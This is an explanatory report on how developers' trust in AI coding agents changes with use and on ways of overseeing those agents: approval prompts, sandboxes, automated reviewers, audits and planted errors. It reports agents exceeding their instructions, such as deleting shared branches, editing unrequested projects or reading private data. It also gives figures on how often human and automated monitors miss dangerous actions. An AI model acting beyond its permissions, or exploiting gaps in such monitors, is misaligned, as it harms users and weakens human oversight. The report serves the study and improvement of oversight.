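The slowdown did not reappear in METR's second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten developers from the first trial finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, and 47 new recruits finished 4 percent faster. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR (2026) thinks the real gain was probably larger, because between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had withheld some tasks from the study to avoid doing them without AI. One withheld tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

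In a reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. People may know where a tool helps them more than average even if they misjudge how much it helps.

Evidence from companies also suggests that AI now speeds up coding. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times and found that both coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity. But after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of code updates needed revisions. That gives developers some reason to trust agents' speed more than the quality of their first drafts. However, reviewers decide what needs revising, so if they are more suspicious of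 AI-written code, some of the extra revisions could reflect their distrust.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The group with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so an accurate opinion of Opus 4.6 would have been a poor guide to Fable 5. The study did not compare either model with unaided work.

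People's estimates are much higher than the early measurements. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) ran between February and April, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. People who used AI more reported larger gains in the value of their work. METR's staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew how much developers had overestimated their speed in 2025. Few of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Still, the results show no sign that heavy use alone corrects an inflated view of a tool's usefulness.

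### How quickly a justified doubt goes out of date

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, that length doubles about every 3.6 months. Suppose a developer stopped giving an agent four-hour tasks in January because half of them failed. If her work followed the same trend, new agents would complete half of all 16-hour tasks by mid-August, and her doubt, though correct in January, would be badly out of date.

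Doubts may also be going out of date faster than before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

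AI tools may improve more slowly at a particular developer's work, especially where nobody can easily check the answer. A doubt can also remain correct after the tools improve. At OpenAI, agents' unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October 2026, but only to 46 percent. A researcher who believed in March that agents usually needed help with such tasks would still have been right in October.

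A user who has stopped delegating a task may never find out that the agent can now do it, because she no longer sees any results. A colleague could tell her, but the colleague's codebase may be easier for the agent. She might also delegate more than she realises. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people said they would use AI for 33 percent of a set of tasks, but the actual rate of use was 47 percent. For the easiest versions, the figures were 20 and 38 percent. However, unplanned use of AI for quick questions does not show her whether it can do the long tasks she has given up on.

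Retrying a task once may not show whether an agent has improved. Suppose the agent used to succeed 40 percent of the time and now succeeds 90 percent of the time. A single retry has a 10 percent chance of failing and wrongly confirming the user's doubt. A single success would also be weak evidence, since the old agent would have succeeded 40 percent of the time. Three successes in a row would be much stronger evidence, because the new agent has a 73 percent chance of producing them and the old one had about a 6 percent chance.

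Heavy users can also hold favourable beliefs about AI that they haven't tested. The developers who kept tasks out of METR's second experiment avoided the comparison that could have shown them how much AI was helping. Someone who uses AI for everything knows little about working without it, just as someone who has given it up knows little about the latest model. Among people who use AI all day, untested beliefs are probably more often favourable than unfavourable.

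### When a heavy user's distrust is good evidence

An output has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, which rises to 60 percent if Ruth rejects it but stays at 20 if Dan does. A manager who hears that both have lost trust in the agent should therefore ask what they rejected and what happened to it. An answer such as "it gets time zones wrong in the billing code, and four of the last ten changes failed for that reason" deserves far more weight than "it's unreliable", because the manager can check the specific complaint and test whether it still holds for later versions of the agent.

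A user's distrust is also more likely to be accurate if it concerns the current model and a task they still give it, and if they could have done the work themselves. Hours of use matter less than how closely they check the model's work. Still, heavier users in METR's survey generally reported more value from AI, so a specific complaint from one of them is less likely to come from a general dislike of the technology.

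Several heavy users who independently reach the same doubt are more convincing than one. In the study of AI-written text, the other four frequent users outvoted the one whose method had stopped working. Voting helps only if people make different mistakes. If ten developers are distrustful because they all heard the same story about a deleted database, their distrust amounts to one report. If all ten judge an agent's code by running it, they may all miss the same security flaws and agree that the code is safe.

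Some distrust concerns something other than errors, such as whether the company behind a tool will protect a user's data. A record of correct outputs is little evidence of that, and the doubt would still apply to a better model.

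## How to oversee AI tools as their users gain experience

People supervise an agent differently once they are used to it, so an arrangement that suits a beginner may not suit the same person a year later. Anthropic's usage study of February 2026 shows how large the difference can be. Among people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 percent of sessions ran with full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions became more common too. People with about ten sessions behind them interrupted Claude in 5 percent of turns, and experienced users did so in about 9 percent. (A turn is the work Claude does between one message from the user and the next.)

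Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder interpreted the same figures less favourably, saying that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. The figures are consistent with both interpretations, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but 91 of every 100 turns still ran without an interruption.

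### Whether users moved from approving to watching

Auto-approve may itself explain part of the rise in interruptions. A user who sees an approval prompt can refuse the action there. Without prompts she has to interrupt the agent to stop it, even if she is no more watchful than before. For this to explain the whole rise, users would have to interrupt about 1 percent of turns in sessions with prompts and 21 percent in sessions without them. (If both kinds of session have equally many turns, the average is then 5 percent when a fifth of sessions are auto-approved and 9 percent when two fifths are.)

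A gap that wide seems unlikely. *SWE-chat* (2026), which collected coding sessions that developers agreed to share, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, whether the agent had written none, some or nearly all of the code they kept. Those groups don't match approval settings exactly, but people who leave nearly all the code to an agent probably use auto-approve more than others.

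Dissatisfied users may also leave. Suppose a third of newcomers auto-approve 40 percent of their sessions and the rest auto-approve 10 percent, for an average of 20 percent. If only the first group stays for 750 sessions, the average rises to 40 percent even though nobody changed their habits. Anthropic grouped accounts by number of sessions and did not discuss people who gave up on the tool, so dropout could account for much of the pattern.

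Users often interrupt Claude for reasons that have little to do with catching a dangerous mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent). Users also interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent), because they had enough help to continue alone (7 percent), or because they had changed their requirements (5 percent). Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

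Anthropic's own employees showed the opposite trend. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. As with OpenAI's researchers, they may have had less to correct or less time to watch.

Anthropic's later publications are mostly about other questions. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions and reports that each prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice. But "expert" there means someone who knows the task well, not someone with long experience of the tool. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, but Anthropic did not break this down by experience. Later figures will also reflect the switch to automated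 review as the default, which began on August 14.

Better evidence about individuals comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents during seven months of 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the share that were approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent between reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last. The median response time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably more because of a longer queue than slower reading.

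The agents' code may have improved over those months, which would make it sensible to approve more of it and comment less. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, but they found that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the calendar date. This suggests that better code is not the whole explanation. Although approval rose on average, reviewers differed: 52 percent became more approving, 28 percent became less so, and 20 percent did not change.

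Software practitioners' self-reports are just as divided. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 69.2 percent said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, but 40.2 percent said they let agents run with little active monitoring, and 33.6 percent said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Anthropic's reading probably fits some experienced users. To find out how many, researchers would need to follow the same users over time and measure how many of the agent's errors each one catches.

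### Approving every step

A system that asks permission for every step doesn't require users to trust the agent, but it depends heavily on their attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97 percent. The company calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

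The approval rate alone is poor evidence of fatigue. If 3 of 300 requests are harmful, a careful user who rejects all three approves 99 percent of all requests, while a careless user who rejects only one approves 99.7 percent. Telling these users apart requires knowing which requests were harmful.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

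The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also ran the study while preparing to make its own automated reviewer the default. Still, even people who caught dangerous commands several times as often would approve many of them.

People did much better in a shorter test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants asked to approve or refuse each action blocked 59.6 percent of the seven. With only 18 decisions to make, more than a third of which called for a refusal, they had little chance to get used to approving. Some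 may also have approved an action that went beyond the request because they liked it.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, only slightly less than the 67 percent among other developers. Reading the code afterwards does not make up for this, because an agent can delete a file or open a list of passwords without leaving a trace in the finished code.

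Approval prompts often give users little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 31 of the reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the changes were less likely to approve several of the riskier types of action without checking. The comparison may have given them something concrete to check, or careful people may be more likely to open it.

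### Reserving review for the actions that matter

Alternatively, the agent can carry out routine actions on its own and ask the user only about consequential or irreversible ones. The user then has to trust the agent with routine work and trust whoever or whatever decides which actions are routine.

Suppose a developer has 25 minutes a day to review an agent's requests. The agent makes 300 a day, of which 3 are harmful. If she skims them all at 5 seconds each, she catches 30 percent of the harmful ones, or 0.9 a day. If she instead reviews 20 selected requests for 75 seconds each, she catches 80 percent of the harmful ones among them. If the requests are selected well, the 20 include an average of 2.7 harmful ones, and she catches about 2.2.

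| How she spends the 25 minutes | Harmful requests she sees | Share she catches | Caught per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skims all 300 | 3 | 30% | 0.9 |
| Reads 20, chosen well | 2.7 | 80% | 2.2 |
| Reads 20, including half the harmful ones | 1.5 | 80% | 1.2 |
| Reads 20, including a third of the harmful ones | 1 | 80% | 0.8 |
| Reads 20 at random | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 |

Careful reading catches more harmful requests than skimming only if the 20 requests she selects include, on average, more than 1.125 of the 3 harmful ones (0.9 divided by 0.8), or 37.5 percent. If she picks the 20 at random, she catches far fewer than she would by skimming, however carefully she reads.

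The choice between selection and skimming also depends on how harmful the missed requests are. Even a good selection lets 0.3 harmful requests a day run unseen, while a skimmer has some chance of catching any of them. If all harmful requests do equal damage, selection is clearly better. Skimming would limit the damage more only if the requests that selection misses were more than 15 times as harmful as those it finds. This could happen if the selection rule overlooks a rare but catastrophic request.

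An automatic filter might be able to choose which requests the developer reviews. Anthropic tested the first stage of its automated reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff's sessions and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. The filter flagged 8.5 percent of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of the dangerous ones. At those rates, it would flag about 28 of the developer's 300 requests, including 2.8 harmful ones on average, and leave her 54 seconds to review each. But 52 cases is a small sample, and other companies' agents may go wrong in other ways.

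People also disagree about what counts as risky. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model label 125 agent actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Turan also simulated a human reviewer who tires. In one version, her chance of judging the *n*th request correctly was

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − 25))

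The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then her accuracy drops by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20 percent. When the system sent her all 125 actions, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64 percent of actions, 42 percent of the dangerous ones got through. Any reviewer whose accuracy falls steeply enough with fatigue will produce this pattern, so the simulation shows that extra requests can reduce safety under plausible assumptions, but not how many requests real people can review before that happens.

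The 25-minute example also assumes that people check requests more carefully when there are fewer of them. Yan's experiment gives a reason to doubt this. One group set standing rules before the simulated day, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40 percent of the unrequested actions, compared with nearly 60 percent among people who approved everything individually. Participants were asked about most of the unrequested actions that went ahead, and approved them.

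Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group separately, so the comparison is not fully randomized. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. They felt as much in control as the other groups, so a user's sense of control seems to be a poor guide to how well a system protects her.

People may engage more with a plan than with a single command. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of Claude's plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some rejections were probably about taste or a change of mind, but they show that users do not approve everything out of habit. Experienced users seem to prefer oversight at this level. *Hedwig* (2026), which presents a system that adjusts how often coding agents ask for input, surveyed 21 of them. Eleven wanted check-ins at key milestones, while 2 wanted them solely for risky or unexpected events.

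### Limits on access

Access limits depend less on the user's trust than the other arrangements do. A correctly set up sandbox works equally well for complacent and suspicious users. It therefore helps protect against the rare, serious errors in the earlier expected-loss argument and against the effects of slow changes in the user's habits.

Limits also leave more attention for the remaining decisions. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that letting actions run freely inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 percent. The developer with 300 requests a day would then have 48, and in the same 25 minutes she could spend about 31 seconds on each instead of 5.

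But a boundary can be too wide for the task. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. It also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the user hadn't requested. Users can also widen the limits as they get used to a tool. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking them first, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Many of the rules were broad enough to cover almost any program.

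Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. More than half of the responses called for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible. A user who can undo a mistake has less to lose, so she needs less trust in the agent.

### Automated review

With automated review, the user relies on a second model instead of her own attention. In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewing model blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6 percent, and it did not get worse over a long session. It did less well on the 52 real cases, where the full system let 17 percent through. In those failures, the system had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy up a set of changes may not have meant to let it overwrite the project's history.

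OpenAI has a similar system. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that agents using it stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval. The system approved around 99 percent of the requests it reviewed and refused 90.3 percent of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. The researchers warn that it does not guarantee security.

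Whether automated review is an improvement depends on how carefully the person it replaces was checking. A reviewer that misses 17 percent of dangerous actions is a large improvement for someone who approves everything without reading. Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully, and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer who uses automated review for all his own coding goes back to checking each step when the agent reviews a colleague's pull request.

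Long experience with an automated reviewer could also produce a new kind of complacency. A user who sees it block something every few weeks may assume that whatever it lets through is safe. If the reviewer and the agent are built on similar models, they may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. The user would not learn this from her own experience with the tool, because neither model would have flagged the error.

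### Random audits and planted errors

Audits can check whether any of these arrangements still works. They are based on the assumption that trust may stop matching a tool's reliability unless someone compares the two. Only 20 percent of developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions, but 57.9 percent of developers in Salerno and colleagues' survey wanted lasting records of what agents had done.

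One person's random audits find very little. In the 25-minute example, the 280 requests that the developer doesn't read include an average of 0.3 harmful ones a day. Suppose she also reads 2 of those 280 at random every working day, or about 40 a month. Even if the selection deteriorates until it misses 2 of the day's 3 harmful requests, and she still recognizes 80 percent of the harmful ones she reads, her audits would find one only about every four months. If 50 developers do the same and pool their results, they read 2,000 requests a month. They would find about 2 harmful ones a month when the selection works well and 11 when it has deteriorated, a difference that a company could act on.

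Yu and colleagues suggest rotating human reviewers so that nobody reviews too much of the agents' code, rechecking long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside the defects found later. They did not test these ideas. The last would give reviewers the delayed feedback that heavy users usually lack.

The share of planted errors that a user notices is a direct estimate of their error detection rate, because the person who planted the errors knows they are there. The estimate needs a fair number of trials. Even if a developer catches 9 of 30 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 48 percent. Anthropic's experiment used one planted error per person, which was enough to measure the group but not any individual. It also did not test whether people became more careful after encountering a planted command.

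Planted errors might keep users alert, since varying reliability kept people more alert in a flight simulation. But Bainbridge's objection to artificial failures applies here, because a user who blames the agent for a planted error will trust it less for no good reason. Telling her immediately that the error was a test should reduce this problem. The system must also prevent the planted action from running, even if she approves it.

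### Displays of the tool's uncertainty

An agent can help direct its user's attention by stopping when it is unsure. This works only if the agent's uncertainty is a good predictor of its errors, and if users don't treat uninterrupted work as proof that there are no errors.

Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 outputs are wrong, and it marks 15 as uncertain, including 7 of the wrong ones. Nearly half of the marked outputs are then wrong, compared with 3.5 percent of the others. A user who checks the 15 closely can catch most of the errors. If she stops checking the other 85 because they are unmarked, she will miss the remaining three through automation bias.

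The evidence on how often agents stop to ask is mixed. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that it stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. In *SWE-chat*, the agent asked in about 3 percent of turns, less often than users interrupted. The two studies drew on different users and may have counted questions differently. Neither shows that the agent asked at the right moments. In Anthropic's data, 35 percent of the stops offered the user a choice between approaches, which may be weak evidence of whether the agent was likely to be wrong.

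In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57 percent of developers wanted an agent to check in when its instructions were ambiguous, and 65 percent wanted it to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists having agents report their uncertainty and flag irreversible actions among the forms of oversight that go beyond approving or rejecting.

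### A place to report doubts

Collecting experienced users' doubts can improve oversight. This assumes that a fall in trust may be evidence about the tool, as a specific, checkable complaint is.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved, such as deleting shared branches of a project after misreading an instruction. It tested its automated reviewer on 52 real cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the agent's action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The company can repeat this test on every later version.

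In *SWE-chat*, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 percent of prompts, but other people usually learn nothing from a correction typed into a session. A company could ask developers to report the task, the version of the tool and the check that exposed the fault, then try the same task again after each release. Repeating the task would also show developers when a doubt was out of date. The company would also need to ask people who have stopped using the tool, because usage records no longer include them.

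### Whether users' own caution is enough

People differ too much for a company to rely on its experienced staff to supply whatever caution an agent requires. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as planning, testing and documentation. Overall differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation, while differences between activities explained only 2.1 percent. The rest includes each person's own pattern across activities and measurement error. An agent's freedom on a given project may therefore depend more on who is using it than on the kind of work.

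Developers who gave agents more freedom did not use more safeguards to compensate, and they tended to approve more actions without close review. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long developers had used agents. Developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approvals without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

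The survey relies on self-reports, and people who pay attention to security may be more willing to admit a lapse. Even so, it gives employers little reason to assume that informed people, or people in sensitive jobs, will be careful enough without support.

Deadlines weaken personal caution further. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described reading nothing when "I need to deliver this in 3 hours", and only testing whether the result works before shipping it. A careful developer on the same team would look slow by comparison. She spends her own time on checking, while much of the harm from a mistake she lets through falls on customers and colleagues.

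Institutional oversight can correct for this by setting limits that don't vary with a person's mood or schedule. OpenAI (2026) describes limiting what its coding agents can access and which systems they can interact with, requiring human approval for some actions, and keeping records that explain the agents' behaviour. Most of the developers in Stack Overflow's April 2026 survey already worked under some such limits. But the manager who sets the limits often sets the deadline too. If she also judges whether the limits are working, she has a reason not to look too closely, so audits are better left to someone who isn't responsible for meeting the deadline.

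### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it.

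Awareness is a modest requirement. In Wu and colleagues' survey, people who knew about incidents were not more careful with approvals, and in experiments, instructions have not prevented automation bias. The article allows stronger measures, including access limits and planted errors, and does not require approval of every step. Anthropic argues that regulators should not require such approval, because it would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. The company benefits from lighter rules, but the low detection rates support its point. A regulator could instead ask for evidence that the people overseeing a system notice its errors.

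Article 14 does not apply yet. The EU had planned to start applying the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III on August 2, 2026. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the duties that the European Commission proposed to postpone, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the final amendments are in force. The rules for the listed uses will now apply from December 2, 2027. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems built into products will apply from August 2, 2028.

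The high-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants, but not writing ordinary software. So even after those dates, most developers who use coding agents will depend on the limits that their employers and the tools' makers choose.
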